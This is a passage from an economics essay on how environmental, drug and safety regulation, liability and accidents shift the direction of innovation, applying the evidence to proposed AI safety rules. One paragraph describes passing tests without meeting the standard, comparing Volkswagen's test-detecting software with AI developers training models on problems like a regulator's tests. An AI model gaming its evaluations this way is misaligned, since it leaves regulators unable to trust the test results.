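The scrubbers show the same pattern. Of those subject to the 1977 requirement, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur and only 17 percent removed more. Most of the others were at plants with low emissions, which the law allowed to remove just 70 percent. Of the scrubbers that started up in the 1990s and were not subject to the older federal rules, 73 percent removed at least 95 percent.

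Patents granted before 1990 made compliance cheaper but did not make the air cleaner. Four years after it was granted, the average one cut each scrubber's running costs by about $4,100 a year. That is small next to average running costs of about $3 million, but many plants benefited. Popp calculates that one patent saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, more than the roughly $1.5 million spent on research per American patent.

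Inventors might also have designed better scrubbers in the 1970s that nobody bought until the law rewarded them. Popp tested this by assuming that patents take 17 years to have their full effect, which would make those from the late 1970s matter most in the mid-1990s. Even under this assumption, the late-1970s patents made almost no difference.

The evidence is weakest for the 1990s, when the data cover only 26 scrubbers. Popp's measure of new knowledge starts in 1990 and then grows, so it would also pick up anything else that improved scrubbers during those years. Plants in the 1990s could also switch to low-sulphur coal instead of buying a scrubber, because railway deregulation had made that coal cheap to transport. More than half of the reduction in emissions in 1995 came from switching fuels. The plants that bought scrubbers were probably those that gained most from a very good one. Popp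 adjusts for coal prices and the sulphur content of the coal, but that may not fully correct for this selection.

Chance probably doesn't explain why so many scrubbers stopped at exactly 90 percent. Someone who only counted patents would have concluded that the permit market hurt innovation.

### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

A ban gives researchers a different reason to change direction, because firms need a replacement for the banned product to stay in business. In 1987 rich countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. These chemicals, used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

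People disagree about whether the agreement caused the research or whether companies accepted it because they already had substitutes. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mention 14 possible substitutes and comparing them with those for 28 industrial chemicals that are unrelated to ozone and had followed similar trends before 1987.

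Patents on the substitutes rose by nearly 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or about 21 more a year for each chemical. Scientific articles rose by more than 500 percent. Dugoua also compared the 14 substitutes, treated as one, with a weighted mixture of other chemicals chosen to match their earlier history, and found increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. The first method counts a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes, which may explain part of the difference. The smaller figures are safer to use, and they are still very large.

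Patents rose gradually, with a clear increase only from 1989. This suggests that companies hadn't been hiding finished inventions, which they would probably have rushed to patent as soon as the agreement made them valuable. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the rise either, since it was about as large for substitutes that never went into consumer products.

CFC manufacturers had started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, when regulation seemed likely. They gave up around 1981, after estimating that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and seeing little sign that governments would act. Chemists had known of many of the substitute molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. Nobody had a reason to pay for that work until the 1987 agreement.

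Dugoua's evidence on crowding out is only indirect. Three-quarters of the organisations that patented on substitutes had never patented on the comparison chemicals, so they can't have neglected those. But they may have neglected other research, such as work on new plastics, which the study doesn't measure.

Similarly, Hounshell, of Carnegie Mellon University, reports that innovation in controlling nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants, came only after strict regulation in Japan, Germany and the United States. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, found that American inventors built on earlier patents from countries that had regulated first.

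### Europe's carbon market and the car industry

The European Union's carbon market provides a more direct test of crowding out. Since 2005, power stations and factories above certain sizes have needed a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Two similar firms could face different rules because one had a plant just large enough to qualify. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares such firms to estimate the market's effect on patents.

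The regulated firms produced up to 10 percent more low-carbon inventions than they would have otherwise, and their patents for other technologies didn't fall. This is the best evidence that a rule can add research in one area without reducing it elsewhere. But the increase in low-carbon patents across Europe was small, at nearly 1 percent, which implies that the regulated firms accounted for only about a tenth of those patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no effect on firms outside the market.

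Car companies, by contrast, seem to have cut back on some kinds of research when they expanded others. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied 3,412 firms with car patents between 1986 and 2005. It called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars "clean" and those for combustion engines "dirty".

Fuel prices changed at different times in different countries, mostly because of taxes, and firms sell in different places. A firm that sold mainly in Germany had more reason to react to a German fuel tax than one that sold mainly in the United States. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, weighting countries by where the firm had sought patents before 1986, since companies tend to patent where they expect to sell.

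When a firm's fuel price was 10 percent higher, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Dirty patents were nearly three times as common, so their number fell by more than the number of clean patents rose. On the sample's averages, a group of firms with 26 clean and 74 dirty patents would move to about 29 clean and 70 dirty. The total hardly changes, so researchers seem to have changed direction with very little loss of research overall.

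Aghion and colleagues also measured path dependence. Knowledge of petrol engines helps a firm a little with electric cars and much more with new petrol engines. A firm with 10 percent more past dirty patents later filed about 5.6 percent more dirty patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, give a good reason to doubt that governments should use prices instead of standards, as the scrubber and fuel-price studies might suggest. They studied car patents from 2000 to 2016, when Europe and the United States introduced much stricter limits on carbon emissions or fuel use. Earlier studies used the level of the standard and found little effect. Rozendaal and Vollebergh instead measured how far the average carmaker still had to go to meet the newest announced target, and counted a standard only if it was mandatory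 and stricter than what carmakers were already achieving.

Measured this way, standards strongly increased clean patents, especially for electric and hydrogen cars. Fuel taxes also seemed to increase them, but changes in the pre-tax fuel price did not. Neither the standards nor the taxes reduced dirty patents.

Announcing limits in advance may matter because research takes years. A carmaker that knows what the limit will be in 2015 can start a battery programme in 2009, whereas a high oil price in 2009 may have fallen by the time the battery is ready. A lenient standard wouldn't have had the same effect, since carmakers could have met it with lighter cars or slightly better engines.

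Unlike the scrubber rule, these standards applied to the average of all the cars a company sold. An electric car that beat the limit by a wide margin let the company sell more large petrol cars, so inventors had a reason to go well past the target. A standard can work much like a price if firms get credit for exceeding it.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a business economist, suggested in a 1991 essay in *Scientific American* that environmental rules could help firms compete with foreign rivals by pushing them to innovate. Economists now distinguish between a weak form of the Porter hypothesis, in which regulation stimulates some innovation, and a strong form, in which that innovation raises the firm's overall performance. If a rule costs a factory $10 million and leads it to invent a process that saves $4 million, only the weak form is true. The strong form would also be true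 if the process saved more than $10 million.

The scrubber, CFC, carbon and car studies all support the weak form. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) tested it more broadly, using data on many American manufacturing industries over time. When an industry's compliance spending rose, its research spending rose afterwards, but the paper found little evidence that the industry obtained more patents.

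The extra research might have gone into adjusting factories to the rules, which rarely leads to a patent. Or environmental patents might have risen while others fell, leaving the total unchanged. Later studies that counted only environmental patents did find an increase, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Rozendaal and Vollebergh conclude from the wider literature that most studies find a significant effect of energy prices or environmental policy on the direction of innovation, but a firm can change direction without inventing more.

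The strong form has a theoretical problem, because a profit-seeking firm shouldn't need a law to make it look for an invention that would more than pay for itself. Supporters reply that managers overlook things, and that a strict rule forces them to re-examine how the factory works. This surely happens sometimes, but the strong form requires it to happen often enough to outweigh the cost.

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) uses nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. The EPA lists counties whose air fails national standards, and polluting factories in those counties face stricter rules. Among the polluting factories that stayed open, stricter rules were associated with an average fall of about 2.6 percent in productivity, meaning the output a factory gets from a given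 amount of labour, equipment and materials.

The true loss was probably larger. Statisticians usually measure output by sales, so a factory that raises its prices to cover compliance costs looks more productive than it is. The factories that suffered most may also have closed and dropped out of the data. A later version of the study (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2011) corrected for both problems and put the loss at 4.8 percent, or $24.4 billion of output a year in 2009 dollars.

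The one exception was that productivity seemed to rise in counties that failed the carbon monoxide standard, mainly at oil refineries. So the strong form may hold in particular industries, but it looks wrong as a general claim about regulation.

These productivity figures count the wages of a worker who runs a filter but not the cleaner air that results, because the factory doesn't sell it. They therefore don't show that the rules were a mistake. They are also weak evidence about long-term research, since a factory can become less productive while its parent company's laboratory does more research.

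ITIF lists twelve conditions that influence whether an environmental rule stimulates innovation, which is a reason to distrust any simple claim that regulation does so. When the conditions are favourable, ITIF recommends that governments set long-term goals on the assumption that innovation will make compliance cheaper. The Montreal Protocol worked roughly like this. Its first target was modest but binding, and a full phase-out became much easier to agree on once companies had started working on substitutes.

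### Could AI rules redirect research towards safety?

Researchers tend to study whatever a regulation measures. The Montreal Protocol targeted damage to the ozone layer, and some of the substitutes that companies adopted don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. An inspector can measure the sulphur in a chimney with an instrument, but regulators have reasonable tests for only some of the dangers of AI models, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network, and weak tests for others. An AI law that tested only for help with weapons and hacking would give developers little new reason to study how people come to depend on their models.

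People also invent ways to pass a test without meeting the standard it is meant to check. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. AI developers could get a similar result less dishonestly by training models on problems like those in the regulator's tests.

California, New York and Illinois avoid the measurement problem by letting developers write their own safety frameworks. The laws themselves mostly reward developers for producing the required documents cheaply, but they may encourage some safety research, since a developer with a poor framework could lose customers or attract stricter laws.

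The approval system that Amodei proposed would give developers a much stronger reason to do safety research. But like the 90 percent scrubber rule, it would lead them to look for cheaper ways to pass, and it would give them no reason to make a model safer once it was good enough to pass.

The government could reward developers for going further by giving safer models a shorter review. For the model in the earlier example, which earns $100 million a month until a rival replaces it, cutting the review from three months to one would be worth $200 million if the rival wasn't delayed. That would pay for a lot of safety research. Liability also rewards continued improvement, because each reduction in the chance of an accident lowers the damages a developer can expect to pay.

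The ratchet effect could either encourage or discourage AI developers from researching better safeguards. Suppose one developer invents a much better safeguard and the regulator then requires it of everyone. The inventor loses some freedom, but its rivals have to spend months catching up. A leading developer might welcome that. It would be less keen if the regulator raised the standard only for the leader's next model.

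Changing research direction should be easier in AI than in the car industry. Moving from engine design to battery chemistry takes new expertise, while much of AI safety research needs the same skills as other AI research, such as training models and running experiments on them. It also uses the same chips, which a company can move between projects in a day. Patents on CFC substitutes took about two years to rise after the Montreal Protocol, and AI research could probably change direction faster. The European carbon market raised total low-carbon patents by only 1 percent because the regulated firms did little of the research. By contrast, a rule on the leading AI developers would cover most frontier research.

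### How much AI research is about safety?

How much safety regulation slows frontier AI depends partly on how much safety research developers already do. Suppose a developer spends 5 percent of its research budget on safety, and a new rule makes it double that share while its total budget stays the same. Its other research falls from 95 to 90 percent of the budget, a cut of about 5 percent. If it had been spending 20 percent on safety, doubling that share would cut its other research from 80 to 60 percent of the budget, or by a quarter.

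A reliable figure for safety's share of AI research spending is hard to find. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending separate final training runs from other research, but they don't separate safety from the rest. Counting published papers is easier, but it misses research that companies keep to themselves and gives a short theoretical paper the same weight as an experiment that used millions of dollars of computing. Safety's share of papers could be quite different from its share of spending, which is what matters for the pace of development.

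Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research, because some of it makes models more capable. For example, researchers developed the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Research on making models more reliable has both effects too, since customers will give more work to a model that makes fewer mistakes.

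In their study of the car industry, Aghion and colleagues used the term "grey" for inventions that make petrol engines more efficient. These inventions reduce pollution per mile, but they also make petrol cars cheaper to run, so people may buy more of them and drive further. In the version of the analysis that counts grey patents separately, when fuel prices rose by 10 percent, clean patents rose by about 8 percent, grey patents rose by about 3 percent, and purely dirty patents fell by about 8 percent.

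If an AI rule mainly encouraged grey research, it would slow development less than the change in budgets suggests. Say a developer moves an amount x of research to safety, and that research advances capabilities a fraction g as much as the research it replaced. The loss to capabilities research is then

x × (1 − g)

If 5 percent of the budget is moved and g is one half, the loss is 2.5 percent. If g were above 1, the rule would speed up development. This would be the strong form of the Porter hypothesis applied to AI, and it has the same theoretical problem, because a developer that knew of such productive research would already be doing it.

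Some safety research, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or protecting the model from theft, does little to make the model more capable. Developers have less commercial reason to pay for this work, so a rule requiring it can probably increase it more. A law that simply required developers to spend a fifth of their research budget on safety would be much less effective, because the cheapest way to comply would be to relabel the reliability research they were already doing.

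## Accidents, lawsuits and public trust when rules are weak

Most of the studies so far measure the burden of a rule compared with having no rule. But without a safety rule, injured customers can still sue, insurers can refuse cover and buyers can go elsewhere, all of which can slow research too. A rule that prevents accidents might therefore protect innovation as well as hinder it.

### Moderate and heavy liability

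A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to research safer products, but also a reason not to launch new ones that might injure people. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found both effects among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products at low to moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. For the average firm, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15 percent.

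The causation could run the other way, because new products attract lawsuits. Viscusi reports in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales, but he accepts that "sorting out causality remains difficult".

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier study, which found that after some American states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, medical device patents fell there compared with other states. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits presumably care less about buying safer equipment. So moderate liability probably encourages some research, at least in medicine.

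### The suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

Galasso and Luo mainly study a case where liability did a lot of damage. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from DuPont, the chemical company. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay.

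DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over the implants. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted the implant maker to promise to cover their legal costs and prove it had enough insurance to do so.

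To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, so the estimate covers products such as heart valves that hadn't caused the lawsuits. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, the average implant category had about 1.0 patents a year, 36 percent fewer than the roughly 1.5 expected from the trend in other devices. The gap kept widening until 1995, which is consistent with suppliers leaving one after another.

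Some companies may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the fall. But leaving out every company that patented in both groups made little difference. Galasso and Luo also checked whether implant makers had simply become afraid of being sued themselves. Foreign makers faced the same American law when they sold in America, but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. American firms' implant patents fell even relative to those of foreign firms, so the shortage of materials does seem to have mattered. (Foreign firms presumably sold less in America, so they also had less to fear from American courts.)

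In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later.

DuPont's polymer research didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A frontier developer sells one general-purpose model to thousands of businesses, much as DuPont sold one polymer. If courts made the developer pay for whatever a medical start-up did with its model, the developer might refuse to sell to medical start-ups and carry on developing models as before. That kind of liability would slow AI products much more than frontier research. But if the model itself were the danger, for instance because criminals could use it to break into computer networks, dropping one group of customers wouldn't remove the risk.

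### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. When many patients sued over one type of device, the litigation lasted about seven years on average. During those years, the defendants were about 40 percent less likely to submit a new device of that type to the FDA. Other firms making the same type of device also cut back, though by less.

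The damage was otherwise limited. New product launches recovered soon after the litigation ended, firms launched as many devices of other types as before, and their patenting didn't slow down. The lawsuits therefore seem to have worked more like a restriction on releasing products than on developing them. Firms hold back products partly because lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were also safer than earlier ones.

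Approval can partly replace this kind of restraint. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law takes precedence over state product liability law for devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, and litigation over those devices fell. AI developers might accept premarket approval more readily if it came with similar protection. But Rogers found evidence that the simplest devices became safer once their makers lost a legal defence, which is a reason to be careful about offering such protection.

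### Reactor building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

An accident can also change what the public will accept, but American reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, which people often blame for the end of reactor building. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports 41 orders in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. By September 1974 electricity companies had already postponed 70 reactors as demand fell and money became harder to raise, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

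Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blame the accident for much more. Companies abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have 200 more reactors today without the accident. They compared the United States with a weighted mixture of other countries, much as Dugoua did with chemicals, and treated the gap after the accident as its effect.

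That gap also reflects everything else that happened to American electricity companies after 1979, such as interest rates of around 20 percent and a large surplus of power stations. The estimate of 200 is hard to believe because orders had nearly stopped by 1978. The abandoned reactors are better evidence that the accident did some harm, although companies had other good reasons to stop building.

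Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, studied reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The study found that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect on construction starts, but that Chernobyl, in 1986, reduced them. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, counted operating reactors in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, the average democracy added about 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before, while other countries showed no change. After adjusting for national income, they found falls of about 1.2 in democracies and 0.3 elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) quotes their estimate that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer reactors worldwide. That figure equals the average fall of 0.301 reactors a year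 multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years, so it assumes that countries would have kept building at the earlier rate until 2024.

This estimate is probably much too high. Most reactors that opened in the late 1980s were ordered in the 1970s, because reactors take so long to build. American companies placed their last order in 1978, so openings would have dwindled soon after 1986 even without Chernobyl. The accident could still have delayed plants under construction, and Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

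Makarin and colleagues are more convincing on how an accident changes politics. Before Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies didn't make members of Congress less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, the same members voted against it more often when they had received more of this money. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but didn't speak more about other safety issues. The accident seems to have given nuclear power's competitors an effective argument against it.

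In America, weak demand came first, and the accidents led to stricter rules and later to more hostile politics. The slowdown also reduced safety, because democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors were more likely to have accidents.

### Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving patients a working copy of a gene, usually inside a modified virus. Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. The university's other gene therapy trials stopped, the FDA demanded closer monitoring, and Gelsinger's father sued. Public and private funding dried up, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*. The FDA didn't approve a gene therapy until late 2017, 27 years after the first trial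 of one.

One death does not explain the whole delay. PLOS's *Gene Therapy Update* (2019) reports that several boys later developed leukaemia after a different gene therapy, and that researchers had to rebuild the viruses before the field recovered. They would have had to do this even if nobody had panicked. James Wilson, who led the Pennsylvania research, told Scientific American that the death was "a precipitating event" but that the field was heading for trouble anyway.

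The case is still a useful warning because the death affected researchers who had nothing to do with the trial. The field did recover. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* reports nine approved therapies worldwide and more than 200 in advanced trials.

### When approval helps sales

Approval can increase demand if buyers can't judge a product for themselves. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the legal scholar Ariel Katz have both made this argument about drugs.

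Suppose half the products on a market are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth $20, but buyers can't tell which is which. They will pay $60, the average. If a good product costs $70 to make, its maker loses money and leaves the market, and only the bad products remain. Now suppose a regulator tests every product for $10 each and admits only the good ones. A good product now costs $80 and can sell for up to $100, so it's worth making again. The test adds $10 in compliance costs but raises the price buyers will pay by $40.

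The clearest evidence for this would come from a rule that covered some products but not similar ones, if buyers then bought more of the good products in the regulated group. Firms would also need to have responded with more research, since higher sales alone could just mean more money for existing products.

The studies of drugs and devices have mixed results. Galasso and Luo cite Grennan and Town's work on coronary stents, tubes that hold arteries open, as evidence that stricter quality requirements can encourage doctors to adopt a product by easing their concerns about it. But Rogers found far more new devices after the FDA relaxed its strictest review, so for those established types of device, the burden of the review must have outweighed any gain in trust.

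Evidence from the 1962 drug law doesn't support the argument either. The law required proof that drugs worked, which should have made doctors more willing to prescribe new ones, but the average new drug's share of sales didn't rise afterward.

Businesses don't seem to be waiting for government approval before they buy AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, although no regulator had approved its models. Some customers may have insisted on private audits, which wouldn't appear in revenue figures. Software companies can also judge a coding model fairly well by trying it on their own code. Approval would be more likely to raise demand from hospitals, which can't learn from a trial like that whether a model makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 cases.

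### Who would pay for an AI accident?

The developer would pay first, if a court held it responsible, but it can't pay more than it has. If an accident with probability q would do damage D, and the developer has assets A, the most it can expect to pay is

q × min(A, D)

Anthropic held about $132 billion in June 2026. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but Anthropic would expect to pay only $132 million, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that to prevent the accident. For a small developer, that amount would be close to zero.

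Insurers could fill some of this gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Trout (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025) argues that this would be especially useful for AI catastrophes, but that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout proposes that governments require the major developers to buy cover for these risks, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

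Critics of the general idea point to insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or that settled for box-ticking. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject. (The company's existence does suggest that somebody is willing to put a price on at least some AI risks.)

Compulsory insurance would slow development only if the premiums were large. For a $50 billion accident with a 0.1 percent chance per year, the fair premium is $50 million, or about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute. If insurers thought the chance was 2 percent, the premium would be $1 billion, nearly 6 percent of that spending. Insurers don't have decades of data on AI disasters to estimate the chance, so a cautious one might charge the higher premium.

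### One developer's accident and everyone's reputation

Perhaps developers don't need courts or insurers to make them careful. A company with Anthropic's sales has a lot to lose if customers stop trusting it. Viscusi argues that buyers who understand the risks pay more for safer products, and that companies supply them without legal pressure.

An accident at one company also hurts others. Vitek's failure left makers of heart valves short of materials. Suppose an accident at one of five AI developers has a 1 percent chance of happening and would cost each of the five $10 billion in lost business. Preventing it would be worth $500 million to the industry but only $100 million to the developer that could prevent it. A safety rule that applied to all five could leave them all better off.

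Accidents don't always hurt the whole industry, though. Galasso and Luo cite another of their studies, in which press coverage of accidents with CT scanners, a kind of X-ray machine, led the industry to innovate more, especially on reducing radiation. Customers may also switch to a rival.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an internet forum post, predicts that a major disaster would lead to severe restrictions on all AI research. The author argues that the public can blame an industry for a nuclear or AI accident, unlike a pandemic, which is a natural event with no obvious culprit. Commenters replied that experts might disagree for years about whether AI was responsible, and that a small accident might change nothing. Both objections are reasonable. The reactor studies suggest that the response would also depend on how much money AI was making at the time.

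A safety rule could speed up frontier AI on balance by preventing a disaster that would delay it. Suppose the rule delays progress by one month and the disaster would delay it by two years. The rule saves time if it cuts the chance of the disaster by more than 1/24, or about 4 percentage points. If the disaster would delay progress by only six months, the rule would have to cut that chance by more than about 17 points.

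## Research that moves abroad

A company that faces a strict rule at home can move some of its business abroad. If it slows down instead, foreign rivals may catch up. How much a national rule slows a technology worldwide depends on which of these happens.

Suppose the world has 100 research projects, and 60 of them are in a country that passes a safety rule. If companies there respond by selling their products abroad first, all 100 projects go ahead, but customers at home wait longer. If they run their tests abroad, all 100 still go ahead, but the country loses the testing work. If they move laboratories, 20 projects might leave and two of those might be abandoned during the move, so the country loses 20 and the world loses two. Or companies might drop ten projects while foreign rivals, who now face less competition, start six new ones, for a net loss of four worldwide.

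A study that counted only domestic projects would report 20 projects lost when laboratories moved abroad and 10 lost when rivals gained ground. Both figures greatly exaggerate the effect on the technology itself.

### American drugs that reached Britain first

After the 1962 drug law, companies more often sold American discoveries abroad first. Grabowski and Vernon studied drugs from American laboratories that went on sale in Britain. Six of the 57 drugs introduced there in 1960–62 reached American patients later than British ones or not at all, compared with 18 of the 28 introduced in 1972–74.

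Britain kept its lead in introducing new drugs for a long time. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, counted new drugs regardless of origin and found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States. *The drug lag* (1989) updated the comparison for 1977–87. Britain was still first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41, but the numbers available in only one country were much closer, at 70 for Britain and 54 for the United States, so the main disadvantage for American patients by then was the wait.

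Early foreign sales also gave companies some income while they waited for the FDA's decision. These sales couldn't replace American ones, though, because the British drug market was only about a seventh the size of the American market, according to Grabowski.

Another American law made the move slower and more expensive by barring companies from exporting drugs that the FDA hadn't approved. To sell a drug in Britain before the FDA approved it, a company needed a factory outside the United States. Grabowski and colleagues give this as one reason the shift took years.

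### Moving the trials but keeping the laboratories

Companies moved many of their early trials too. Louis Lasagna and William Wardell surveyed fifteen large American drug firms, which did about 80 percent of the industry's research. Before 1966, these firms ran almost all their first human tests in the United States. By 1974, they ran about half abroad.

Companies tested drugs abroad even though the FDA had generally refused to accept foreign trial data, which meant repeating the work for any drug they wanted to sell in America. Fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human trials ever reached the market, so a company could test ten drugs abroad, drop the failures, and pay for American trials of only the few that looked promising.

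American drug firms kept most of their research in the United States after a 1962 law roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. Grabowski reports that the share of their research spending that went abroad rose from 5 percent in 1961 to 15.4 percent in 1974, which left about 85 percent at home. Over the same period, their research spending in the United States doubled after inflation.

Foreign companies may have gained more than American laboratories lost. Between 1969 and 1972, drug research spending grew by 4 to 8 percent a year in the United States and by 14 to 25 percent in six other rich countries. Some of the faster growth abroad would have happened anyway. Japan's whole economy, for example, was growing much faster than America's.

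Companies still look abroad for quicker early trials. Duke-Margolis (2026) describes Australia's system as an example of how first trials in people could start sooner than they do in the United States.

### How China's drug industry caught up

The share of the world's drug development originating in China rose from 8 percent in 2015 to 32.3 percent in 2024, according to a medical journal study reported in Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026). The United States passed nothing like the 1962 law in those years, so a new American regulatory burden can't explain the rise, but China did reform its own regulator.

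China's drug regulator had been slow. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports that it finished 5,261 applications in 2014 and had a backlog of 18,597, about three and a half years of work at that pace. A company couldn't start human trials until the regulator approved them, whereas in the United States it could start if the FDA didn't object within 30 days.

A reform that began in 2015 made the agency faster without making it more lenient. The agency charged higher fees and used the money to hire reviewers, much as the FDA had done in the 1990s, and by 2018 it had about 800, up from about 70. It also published its criteria and raised the penalties for faking data.

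Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drug. The number of new drugs cleared for trials in 2018–21 was 68 percent higher in categories where the wait for permission to start trials fell by an extra 227 days. New firms accounted for half of the increase. Jia and colleagues also credit the reform with 38 percent of the growth in drugs aimed at biological targets that American companies hadn't tried.

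*From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect from the approval reform, an increase of about 8 percent in the number of trials, and attributes the largest share of the growth to a change in health insurance. From 2016 the national insurer agreed to cover new drugs if companies cut prices, usually by 50 to 60 percent. Companies sold about four and a half times as much of each drug, so revenue from these drugs doubled on average. The insurance change explains 43 percent of the growth in cancer trials between 2016 and 2024. More scientific knowledge and returning researchers explain another 24 percent, which leaves about a third unexplained.

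The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The 68 percent figure compares some categories with others, so it doesn't measure the reform's effect on Chinese research as a whole. If companies moved projects from slow categories to fast ones, the figure is too high. The insurance and approval reforms also came within about a year of each other. If they favoured the same diseases, each estimate may include some of the other reform's effect.

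Trials didn't increase for diseases where insurance coverage hadn't expanded, which is the best reason to side with Barwick and colleagues. If shorter waits alone had been enough, trials for some of those diseases should have increased too. Faster approval probably helped, especially for new firms, but having customers who could pay helped more.

Little of this research seems to have moved from the West. Chinese firms accounted for 88 percent of the increase in company trials, while multinationals ran about as many as before. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the insurance reform will eventually lead to about 60 extra cancer drugs. American firms face stronger competitors, but patients everywhere may get more drugs.

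### Do environmental rules drive factories away?

Economists have studied whether regulation pushes factories abroad much more than whether it pushes laboratories abroad. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that polluting industries will move to countries with lax rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review, *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, found that stricter rules increase imports of goods whose production is polluting, but usually not by much.

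One study in the review covered trade between 42 countries and found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10 percent, imports between them rose by 0.2 percent. The cost of complying with environmental rules is usually small. In 2005 it was 0.4 percent of revenue for the average American factory, and only about 1 percent even for steelmakers and oil refiners. Wages, transport and the cost of abandoning a working plant matter more to where companies produce.

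Distance strongly affects whether firms move to avoid regulation. Within New York State, counties under strict air pollution rules attracted nearly 63 percent fewer relocating plants than other counties. A firm that moves to the next county can keep its workers and customers.

The evidence on investment abroad is mixed. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study by Rema Hanna in which stricter rules at home led American multinationals to hold 5.3 percent more assets abroad and produce 9 percent more there. But a study of British firms found no such effect. *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location* (Saussay and Sato, 2024) found that a 10 percent wider gap in energy prices led to 3.2 percent more cross-border acquisitions. However, a firm can buy a foreign factory without closing one at home, and the paper's simulations suggest that a carbon price in one country would have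 only a modest effect.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

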